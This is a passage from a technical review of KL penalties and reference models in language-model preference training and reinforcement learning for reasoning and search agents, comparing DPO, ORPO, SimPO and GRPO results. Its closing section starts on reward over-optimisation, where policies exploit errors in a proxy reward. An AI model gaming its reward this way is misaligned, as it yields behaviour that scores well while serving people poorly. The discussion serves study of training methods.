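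ORPO's SFT term keeps the chosen response likely, which standard DPO doesn't do. But it pulls the policy toward the chosen responses in the dataset rather than toward an earlier model. If those responses are full of bold text or disclaimers, ORPO trains the policy to write that way, even when the rejected responses have the same features and a preference loss alone would not favour them.

ORPO's reported advantage over DPO depended on the β used for DPO. A Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scored 13.42. Liu and colleagues trained Zephyr's SFT model with DPO at β = 0.01 and scored 16.25. However, they tuned only DPO and took the ORPO score from a public leaderboard, so their result refutes the claim that ORPO is better but does not show that it is worse.

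### Comparisons with equal tuning

To compare the methods fairly, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, started them all from the same SFT model, added a β to ORPO, and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates per method. The table shows win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summarisation and an 8-billion-parameter one on Arena-Hard.

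| Method | Reference in the loss | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | yes | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | no | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO, without its SFT term | no | 90.2% | 20.9% |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points, so the differences are small at best. On Mistral-7B, SimPO led on Arena-Hard and IPO led on AlpacaEval 2. Comparing the two responses directly in the loss mattered more than including a reference model. Methods that scored each response separately generally did worse on both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral-7B.

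ORPO's SFT term, which acts as its regulariser, hurt performance in a separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model. The original one-stage ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only the preference term raised the score to 24.1, about the same as DPO's 23.4, but keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they added an SFT loss to DPO. The best coefficient was 0.03, which made the added term initially only about 6% as large as the DPO loss. A little supervised training on the chosen responses may help keep their probability high, but a lot of it interferes with learning the preferences.

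These results undermine the claim that the reference term holds back DPO's benchmark scores, since removing it gains little once every method is well tuned. They are weaker evidence about inherited habits, because all the tuned methods began from the same SFT model, and a policy can keep that model's habits if training is too short to change them. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that β also limits the size of updates in losses that have no reference.

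The reference seemed to help when the starting model was weak. When SFT used only 1% to 5% of the usual data, DPO and IPO outperformed SimPO and ORPO. With about 10%, all the methods came close to their full scores. A barely trained SFT model has little good behaviour to preserve, so the benefit probably comes from stability. Subtracting its log-probabilities still removes differences between responses, such as length, that have little to do with which one people prefer.

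## Whether the penalty limits gains in long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and developers train them mainly with RLVR, in which a program checks the result. Developers want this training to change how the model works through a problem, so a penalty for moving away from the old model looks like an obstacle. The argument that it caps reasoning ability goes like this:

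1. The best penalised policy only reweights responses that the reference model can already produce.
2. New reasoning strategies are very improbable under the reference model.
3. Developers set β high enough to keep them improbable.
4. A policy trained with the penalty therefore can't reason much better than its reference model.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blaming the penalty for RLVR's failure to take models beyond what their base models can do. The claim about reweighting is true but rules out little. The argument depends mostly on how large β is and on whether something other than the penalty keeps new strategies from appearing.

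### What the best policy could solve

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. By the log-odds identity, the best policy's odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). That gives these success rates:

| Reference model's success rate | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
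| 1 in 100 | 22% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 2.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

Most published experiments on reasoning use a β of 0.04 or less. At those values, the optimal policy would solve nearly every problem that the reference model solves once in a billion attempts.

No real network gets near these figures, because the calculation assumes that the policy can make correct answers more likely and change nothing else. Raising a success rate from 40% to 60% would then require a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. But a network has no list of correct answers to new problems. It improves by acquiring general habits, such as checking intermediate results, which change the wording of every response, including incorrect ones. If these changes add 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the same improvement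 requires 10 nats. The penalty is then 0.01 at β = 0.001, which is small compared with the 0.2 gain in reward. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.4, which exceeds the gain, so the policy does better by not changing.

### How the penalty grows with length

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a small change in style becomes expensive in a long response. The last three columns give the penalty in units of reward when the policy departs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats a token:

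| Response length | Total KL | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2 nats | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 tokens | 200 nats | 0.02 | 0.2 | 8 |

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.002 hardly matters, a penalty of 0.2 cancels a fifth of the reward, and a penalty of 8 outweighs anything the policy could gain. A β that suits short chat answers can therefore be far too large for long reasoning.

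These totals apply when developers subtract the penalty from the reward of the whole response, as in InstructGPT. GRPO usually puts the KL term in the loss instead and averages each response's terms over its tokens, as in the standard formula given in *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. At each token, the reward signal and the penalty then shrink together as responses grow, so the balance between them is the same in a response of 20,000 tokens as in one of 200.

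GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation across responses to the same prompt, which weakens the penalty on hard problems. If half the responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a nominal β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. If one response in 16 is correct, the same β acts like about 0.01.

A penalty on each token can still hold a policy back. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed such a penalty on a simple planning task, in which a model must find a route through a network one node at a time. They proved that when training settles, the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

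base(step) · exp( p(step)/β ),

where p is the chance that the step belongs to a successful route, given how the policy continues.

Suppose the base model takes a useful step 1% of the time, and that taking it raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. At β = 0.04, the trained policy takes the step only 11% of the time, while at β = 0.001 it does so almost every time. If good reasoning consists of many steps that each help a little, a β of 0.04 could suppress much of it, even though the policy that exactly optimises the objective over whole responses would solve nearly every problem.

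### What "KL penalty" means in the code

Experiments that report the same β may not apply the same penalty, because they estimate the KL divergence in different ways. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, use the log-ratio for each sampled token,

ln( π / ref ),

where π and ref are the two models' probabilities for that token. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, use a common alternative that is never negative:

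ref/π − ln( ref/π ) − 1.

Both estimates have the right average, but their gradients, which drive training, can differ. The effect also depends on whether developers put the estimate in the reward or the loss. Putting the log-ratio in the reward gives the gradient of the usual reverse KL. If developers put it in the loss and differentiate it on samples from the current policy, its gradient averages to zero, so it has no systematic effect.

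Differentiating the alternative estimate in the loss gives the sampled token's log-probability a coefficient of 1 − ref/π. Over tokens drawn from the current policy, this averages to

Σ π · (1 − ref/π) · ∇ln π = −Σ ref · ∇ln π = ∇KL( ref ‖ π ),

because Σ π · ∇ln π is zero. So the common estimator, which measures the reverse KL correctly on average, trains the policy as if the penalty were the forward KL at each token.

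The difference is large for rare tokens. The table shows how strongly each version resists a change, before multiplying by β. It omits constants that average to zero. Positive values lower a token's probability, and negative values raise it.

| Version | Token raised from 0.1% to 50% | Token lowered from 50% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | 6.2 | −6.2 |
| Common estimator in the loss | 1.0 | −499 |
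| CARE-RFT's skewed KL | 0.02 | −3.8 |

The −499 applies only when the policy samples the token, which it now does once in 1,000 draws, so its average effect is about 0.5.

Li and colleagues object that the penalty's push against raising a token's probability grows without limit as the token's reference probability approaches zero. They argue that the penalty then overwhelms the reward on the tokens that could lead to new strategies. The objection holds when the log-ratio is in the reward, although the push grows only logarithmically. It hardly applies to the common estimator in the loss, whose push against raising a token's probability never exceeds 1.

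By contrast, Huang and colleagues, who proposed the χ² penalty, argued that KL restrains rare responses too little. But they were concerned with learned rewards, which are unreliable for such responses. When a program checks the answer, a rare response that earns the reward is usually correct.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

The largest measured cost comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 base models on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. They compared no penalty, an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.04, and their own replacement at the same β. The replacement measures the policy's divergence from a mixture of 80% current policy and 20% reference model, which caps the penalty on tokens that have become likelier. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO:

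| Training | MATH, solved within 4 attempts | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Skewed KL penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The calibration error is the average gap between how consistently the model gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

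The ordinary penalty removed between 36% and 54% of the gain on MATH across two model sizes and three training algorithms. It also prevented nearly all of the drop on TruthfulQA that occurred without it.

The skewed penalty kept most of both benefits, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cap on rare tokens. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was weaker overall. For small changes in the policy, a mixture containing 80% of the policy itself scales the penalty by (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, so a nominal β of 0.04 acts like an ordinary β of 0.0016. Their ablation fits either explanation: as the policy's share of the mixture rose from 0 to 40% and then 80%, the MATH score rose from 51.0% to 56.2% and 60.0%. Testing an ordinary penalty at β = 0.0016 would show whether the cap adds anything, but they kept β at 0.04 throughout.

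A weak ordinary penalty seems to limit gains only slightly. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO at β = 0.001 and again without the penalty. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With an extra reward for short answers, removing the penalty changed accuracy by 0.2 points. With the paper's own reward, which favours answers that depend closely on the question, removing it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. The differences are small and their direction varies, so they are probably noise.

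This comparison doesn't test long reasoning, because the GRPO answers averaged under 800 tokens overall and about 1,300 on the hardest problems, which came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Still, β was 40 times smaller than in the CARE-RFT experiments, which is enough to explain why the two results differ.

*DAPO* does involve long reasoning, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. It drops the KL term on the grounds that a policy learning to reason at length moves far from its starting model anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary. This argument is weak as it stands, because the penalty could still be useful even if it hinders a policy that has to move far. A better reason is implicit in the reward, which is based only on the final answer and computed by rule, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

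The DAPO paper reports that Qwen2.5-32B, trained from the base model, reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% in DeepSeek's earlier run on the same model. Its results table starts with plain GRPO at 30% and adds one technique at a time. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing prompts for which the policy's responses were all correct or all incorrect. None of the steps isolates the effect of the KL term.

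One of the other steps loosens clipping, a separate limit on how much rare tokens can gain in probability. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept responses more varied and increased the score from 36% to 38%. Clipping can therefore slow the spread of a new strategy even without a KL penalty.

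### When a stronger penalty helps

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, varied β over a much wider range, from 0.001 to 0.3. They built a benchmark, ModeBench, of problems with several correct solutions, and wrote checkers that identify which solution a response has found. Their measure of diversity is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions.

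They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared the penalty with a method of their own, which stores one example of every solution found and keeps training on all of them equally. These are the results at β = 0.3 on two of the tasks:

| Task | Method | Solved within 8 attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 82.5% | 0.93 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 79.7% | 0.56 |
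| MathIR | KL penalty | 20.7% | 0.10 |
| MathIR | Replay | 81.6% | 0.04 |

PantryPlan requires plans that satisfy constraints on ingredients, and MathIR requires algebra solutions, which can follow several routes. The strong penalty did well on PantryPlan but very poorly on MathIR. The table compares it with replay rather than with unpenalised training, so the 61-point gap on MathIR combines the penalty's harm with replay's benefit. Averaged over the three tasks where the starting model's diversity was measurable, models trained with a larger β preserved more diversity but solved fewer problems.

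The planning theory may explain why the tasks differ. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, the base model's probability multiplies everything else. The penalty therefore helps preserve valid steps that the base model already takes reasonably often, but keeps the probability of rarer ones low. PantryPlan's starting model was already highly varied, with a diversity of 0.91. A larger model from the same family solved 88% of PantryPlan problems before any training but only 23% of MathIR problems, so the 0.5-billion-parameter model was probably a poor reference for algebra.

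Wang and colleagues tested the theory with a one-layer transformer on a random network of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on its training routes, but the variety of its answers kept shrinking until it gave only one route for each pair of nodes. Accuracy on new pairs began to fall as variety disappeared. With the penalty, the policy kept several routes and overfitted less, but its training accuracy stayed lower. These are tiny models, and the formula assumes that the next step depends only on the current node and the target. The theory explains the direction of the ModeBench results but can't predict a good β for a large model.

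### A tiny penalty with a moving reference

*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping the penalty because reports in favour of removing it mostly concern base models with no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA instead started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent chains of reasoning. This fits the planning theory, since a capable reference model has more worth preserving.

The researchers set β to just 0.0001. They trained on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and they intervened whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. At several of these points they copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser. They reasoned that without these resets, the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved, leaving little room for further learning.

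First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for special tags. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on several harder categories of puzzle.

The evidence that the penalty contributed to these gains is indirect. In one ablation, adding it to GRPO slowed the collapse of entropy, which otherwise fell sharply early in training. Raising the upper clipping limit and adding an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed the collapse too. The researchers chose to combine the penalty with the higher clipping limit, but they don't compare final accuracy with and without the penalty.

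Even a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 could preserve variety among correct answers over a long run while hardly limiting accuracy. Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds at the optimum for any positive β. But at β = 0.0001, a reward lead of 0.01 adds 100 to the optimal log-odds, so the penalty can't suppress a strategy that visibly improves results.

The resets are also hard to evaluate. When the researchers extended their first run without one, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, and training recovered after a reset. But each reset both updated the reference model and restarted the optimiser, and restarting the optimiser alone might have been enough. Later resets also coincided with other changes, such as an increase from 16 to 32 sampled responses per prompt.

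The report also mentions sudden spikes in measured KL divergence, which the choice of estimator could exaggerate. If a token's probability has fallen from 50% to 0.1%, the common estimator returns 493 when the policy samples that token. A few such tokens can raise the measured average without any broad change in the policy.

Resetting the reference model loosens any limit the penalty puts on gains, because repeated rounds act like a smaller β. Four rounds at β = 0.0001, if each reached its optimum, would be equivalent to a single round at 0.000025. But 0.0001 is already very small, so the reason to reset in this experiment is probably to keep training stable rather than to reach a better optimum.

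### The limit set by sampling

A policy trained on its own samples can learn only from solutions it happens to find. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses has a 0.16% chance of containing a correct one. Otherwise, every response gets the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that problem because it learns from differences within the group. Removing the penalty does not change this. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy under the penalty would solve the same problem nearly every time, so in this case sampling limits gains much more than the penalty does.

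Confusing the two limits has affected the larger dispute over whether RLVR creates new reasoning abilities or only draws out those the base model already had. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Deng and colleagues recount that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, found that RLVR models beat their base models at small k, but that the base models catch up or overtake them at large k. This suggests that training mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find.

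The pattern is weaker evidence against new abilities than it first appears. A model may learn to solve some problems during training but, as its answers become less varied, lose its occasional successes on others. Its pass@k can then stay level or fall even though it now solves problems that the base model never would. *Scaling Up RL* measures first-attempt accuracy on mathematics and code, which can't distinguish new abilities from existing ones either, because it rises whether training creates a solution or makes an existing one more frequent.

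The pattern is not evidence that the KL penalty is the cause, either. d'Aliberti and colleagues used no reference penalty in their ordinary runs, and diversity still fell in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22. They propose that a feedback loop causes the decline. The policy samples a slightly more common solution more often, so it reinforces that solution more and then samples it even more often. A rare solution seldom appears in a group, and its expected contribution to the gradient shrinks along with its probability.

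Their replay method breaks the loop by training on stored solutions whether or not the policy still samples them. Adding it to a variant of GRPO raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by an average of 34 points on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 28 points on the 3-billion-parameter one. Neither arm used a KL term, so the penalty can't account for the gain. Replay also takes more computation, because the model trains on the stored examples as well as on fresh ones.

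In one MathIR experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and another algorithm, MaxRL, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37% without replay, then fell to zero. With replay, it ended at 74%. This result comes from a single random seed, but it shows that a model can completely lose solutions it has already found.

The limit set by sampling can move during training, so the base model's initial success rate doesn't determine how far training can go. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, policy-gradient training has the same loss as supervised training on the policy's own correct responses. Its advantage over ordinary supervised training is that the dataset grows as the policy improves and finds solutions that were absent from the original data. Those solutions help it find others. A problem that the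 base model solves once in a billion attempts may become solvable after the policy has learned from easier ones. A strong KL penalty could therefore do indirect harm by keeping the policy too close to its reference to find the intermediate solutions.

The argument that the penalty limits gains therefore holds only when β is fairly large or the reference model is poor. At β = 0.04, the penalty has reduced small models' gains in mathematics by a third to a half. At β = 0.001 or below, no experiment has shown a clear reduction, although nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison on responses of 10,000 tokens or more. The experiments with a known penalty all used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in the largest reasoning models. Many developers leave the KL term out, as Lambert observed of recent RLVR recipes.

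### Reversing the direction of the penalty

Deng and colleagues propose keeping a penalty but using the forward KL, which doesn't confine the policy to the reference model's support. They add an entropy bonus and prove that, outside that support, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the bonus's weight. In a second version, they also flatten the reference distribution where rewards are low, to encourage more exploration there.

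They trained Qwen2.5 base models with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and measured pass@1024 on two years of AIME problems:

| Training | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Forward KL, flattened reference | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

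Forward KL looks better overall, but each test has only about 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three points. Neither version is consistently better. At 7 billion parameters, the simpler version scored nine points below the base model on the 2024 problems.

Deng and colleagues also report that ordinary GRPO solved between 12.5% and 25% of the problems that the base model failed in all 2,048 attempts, while the version with the flattened reference solved between 12.5% and 47.9%. If the reverse KL had confined the policy to what the base model could do, GRPO should have solved none.

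The result is less striking than it sounds, because the sets of failed problems were small and were chosen using the base model's own failures. Its scores imply that each set had at most 11 problems, and it scores zero on them because any problem it solved was excluded. The base model might well have solved a few in 2,048 fresh attempts, and its score on those attempts would be the fair baseline for the trained models.

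The experiment may not compare the two directions of KL. If the GRPO baseline used the common estimator in the loss, as GRPO usually does, it was already following the gradient of the forward KL. Differentiated in the same way, the estimator that Deng and colleagues use for their method gives the gradient of a third quantity, half the average squared log-ratio under the reference model. Their method also has an entropy bonus, which could explain some of the extra exploration. They include no run without a KL term, so the results can't show whether changing the penalty's direction works better than removing it.

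## Whether the penalty limits search and tool-using agents

An agent that searches the web or runs code writes some reasoning and a query, reads the text the tool returns, and continues from there, often for several turns. A KL penalty might hold back such an agent more than a model that only reasons, because the reference model may seldom call the tool. Experiments so far, mostly on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, don't show this effect at the coefficients developers normally use.

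### KL divergence over several turns

Much later work on search agents builds on the training method in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The policy writes a query between two markers, and a search engine returns three passages from Wikipedia. This repeats until the policy answers or reaches the turn limit. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the recorded one.

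Let y₀, y₁, … be the text the policy writes and o₀, o₁, … the text the tool returns. The probability of the whole trajectory is

π(y₀ | x) · tool(o₀ | y₀) · π(y₁ | x, y₀, o₀) · tool(o₁ | y₁) · …

The reference model's version has the same tool factors, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. The divergence is then

KL = E[ Σ ln( π(yₜ | all earlier text) / ref(yₜ | all earlier text) ) ],

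where the average is over trajectories that the policy produces with the tool. As *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, adding up the penalty step by step gives the divergence between whole trajectories only if later steps count in full. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives a version with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a change 20 steps in counts for only 36% as much as one at the start, and later rewards shrink equally.

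Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved text, leaving it out of both the policy loss and the KL term. The KL formula requires this. Without masking, the penalty would also measure how differently the policy and the reference model predict passages that neither wrote, and those passages can be far longer than the query. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, masking raised average exact match over seven question-answering benchmarks from 34.3% to 43.1%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of masking the KL term, because much of the gain may come from masking the policy loss, which would otherwise train the model on text it didn't generate.

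Retrieved text still affects the penalty as context. After the policy searches, the penalty measures how far its answer departs from what the reference model would write given the same query and passages. The reference model therefore needs to be good at using evidence, but not at finding it.

### When the reference model seldom calls the tool

Prompting alone often produces little tool use. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model search and a Python interpreter. On AIME problems, the model averaged 0.20 tool calls per problem before GRPO training and between 1.1 and 1.2 afterwards.

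The table shows the KL penalty for going from a low calling rate to calling the tool on every problem, if nothing else changes. The last column gives the chance that a group of five attempts by the untrained policy contains at least one tool call to learn from.

| Reference model's calling rate | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.01 | Chance of a call in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
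| 20% | 1.6 nats | 0.002 | 0.016 | 67% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.005 | 0.046 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.5% |

If calling the tool raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, the gain would exceed every penalty in the table. A bigger obstacle is that the policy fails to try the tool, just as it fails to try rare solutions in long reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. They normally fine-tune on 10,000 examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. Skipping that stage cut the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) on HotpotQA from 54.1 to 32.7. Removing either of their two changes to the reinforcement learning lowered the score by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning first usually changes the reference model as well as the starting policy, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the penalty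 from the effect of the lack of samples.

The penalty can matter more when an agent needs many unusual actions in a row. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which studies web agents, assumes that the reference model gives every available action some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, the divergence can't exceed 6.9 nats per step, or 104 nats over 15 steps. In this worst case, the penalty is 0.10 at β = 0.001 but 1.04 at β = 0.01, which is enough to cancel a reward of 1 for success.

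### Raising the coefficient on a search agent

The cleanest test of the reference penalty comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Search-R1 method at two values of β and kept everything else the same:

| β | Exact match | Questions where the agent retrieved the answer | Accuracy on those questions |
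|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.36% | 45.79% | 65.98% |
| 0.005 | 36.61% | 45.45% | 63.31% |

Multiplying β by five lowered exact match by 0.75 points and hardly changed how often the agent found the answer. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for either setting. Their own method had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across three seeds. If Search-R1 varies as much, two runs with identical settings would typically differ by about as much as these two did. The average also gives equal weight to seven benchmarks. One of them, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions, so seven more wrong answers there would account for the whole drop.

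The main experiment, which also used β = 0.005, provides better evidence against a ceiling. It adjusted each token's share of the credit by at most 10%, to give good searches more credit when the final answer was wrong and correct answers less when the agent had ignored evidence it could have found. Exact match rose to 43.06%, and the agent retrieved the answer for 64.68% of questions. A β of 0.005 therefore allows much better searching than ordinary Search-R1 training achieves.

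Liu and colleagues blame the reward for the shortfall. They prove that when the reward is 1 or 0, the total credit GRPO gives to attempts that found evidence is proportional to how much more often those attempts are right than attempts that didn't. If the model can guess equally well from memory, finding evidence gets no net credit. On Bamboogle, ordinary training reduced the share of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer from 35.2% to 19.2%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would, if anything, have opposed that decline.

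### Conflicting results from other agents

Two studies of PPO on multi-turn tasks reach opposite conclusions. *RAGEN* (2025), which trains agents on puzzles and simulated shopping, reports that removing the KL term raised peak performance and delayed collapse. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that coefficients above 0.001 made training more stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text-based games, and its best run used 0.01. But the guide also varied temperature, learning rates and discounting, and it tested on only 100 episodes, so its evidence about the penalty is limited.

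In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty when training agents that run code, arguing that it hinders exploration. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat an earlier tool-trained model by about two points on average over five mathematics benchmarks, but they also loosened clipping and gradually raised the tool-call limit from two to four, and report no run with the penalty restored. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also removes the penalty for its 1.5-billion-parameter agents, but describes the resulting performance only as comparable.

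Bai and colleagues found that when sampling repeatedly at large k, the base model prompted to write code had a higher pass@k than the trained policy. Training used no KL penalty, so the penalty didn't cause this difference. For a developer who plans to sample many answers, the loss of variety during training may matter more than any limit from the penalty.

Developers haven't settled on a KL coefficient. *Turn-PPO* (2025) uses 0.001 for its GRPO agents, *RELACE* (2026) uses 0.01, and *Harness-1* (2026), a search agent, uses 0. *VETTA* (2026) uses 0.01 on three benchmarks and 0 on a fourth. Some of its tasks give a reward of 10 for success, so unless the algorithm rescales rewards, a coefficient of 0.01 on those tasks is as weak as 0.001 with a reward of 1.

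The evidence does not show that a reference penalty of this size limits agents' performance or reliably stabilises training. The best-controlled comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model and at most five turns, so it can't rule out a limit for much larger agents or for software work that takes hundreds of tool calls.

### A selective penalty between successive policies

A different kind of KL term has produced clearer gains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, measure divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, not from a frozen reference model. They add

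γ · ln( π_new(token) / π_old(token) )

to the GRPO objective, with γ = 0.1. Because the samples come from the old policy, the average of the log-ratio is minus the KL divergence with the old policy first, so adding it discourages drift.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps in each of four ways:

| Tokens to which the KL term applies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (Search-R1 with GRPO) | 0.388 |
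| All | 0.398 |
| Those that have become less likely | 0.417 |
| Those that have become less likely, in responses with above-average reward | 0.429 |

Applying the term to every token raised the average score by one point. The seven scores listed for that version average 0.401, so the gain may be slightly larger. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3.7 on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues report one score per version and don't report variation across seeds, so a one-point difference could be noise.

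The selective version's 4.1-point gain is more convincing, and that version also beat GRPO by 6 and 10 points on two 3-billion-parameter Llama models. The paper's headline 10.6-point gain comes from comparing its best model with Search-R1's published score rather than with a matched run.

The selective term helps because the ordinary GRPO update multiplies a token's learning signal by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a useful search word falls to 1% of its old probability, the signal that would restore it also falls to 1%. The selective term adds a constant 0.1, which is ten times the remaining signal when the token's advantage (its rescaled reward) is 1. It never penalises making a new action more likely, so it can stabilise training without discouraging new ways of searching.

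In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trace collapse to a similar loss of probability. Failed attempts often begin with a good query. By about step 140 of one run, the first search in roughly 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it lowers the probability of those good queries along with that of the wrong answers. As probabilities fall, the harmful updates grow until training breaks down.

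Their remedy applies a penalty only when the probability of a response's actions falls, and only to the tokens responsible. It produced relative score improvements of 45% on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% on a 7-billion-parameter one. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) objects that such a constraint may limit exploration. The cause of collapse is also disputed. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including outputs that settle into a fixed template regardless of the question.

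A penalty toward the frozen reference model is poorly suited to training search agents, because it may discourage good queries that the reference model rarely produces. Jin and colleagues included such a penalty in their GRPO objective, but the reward still collapsed after many steps, while PPO remained stable.

### DPO on agent trajectories

DPO can also train on pairs of trajectories, as *Thomson* does with research-agent data. The implicit reward, like the KL penalty, has to leave out tool output. Otherwise, the loss would reward the policy for predicting the passages that tools returned in the chosen trajectory.

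The derivation of DPO also assumes that the same tool call always gets the same reply. Its formula for the best policy makes whole high-reward trajectories more likely, including the tool replies in them. If a live search engine returns a useful page only half the time for the same query, the formula would make that page come back more often, which no policy can do. A fixed retriever over a frozen copy of Wikipedia avoids this problem.

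Jin and colleagues don't test DPO or SimPO on search agents. They mention the two methods only when reviewing earlier work, saying that both suffer from training on off-policy data and don't consistently match reinforcement learning. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied is another plausible risk, because it is worst for pairs of similar responses, and two attempts at the same question often start with nearly the same query.

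## What the penalty protects against

A penalty that reduces performance only slightly is worth keeping if it prevents something worse. Developers credit it with stopping policies from exploiting errors in the reward, keeping their behaviour close to what trusted people would do, preserving abilities the model already had, and preventing collapse during training. The evidence for these benefits varies, and other methods can often provide them without a frozen reference model.

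### Exploiting the reward

Over-optimisation means that the score used in training keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. In the standard demonstration, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) treated one reward function as the truth and trained policies on a simpler proxy for it. As the policies moved away from their starting model, the true score rose at first and then fell.

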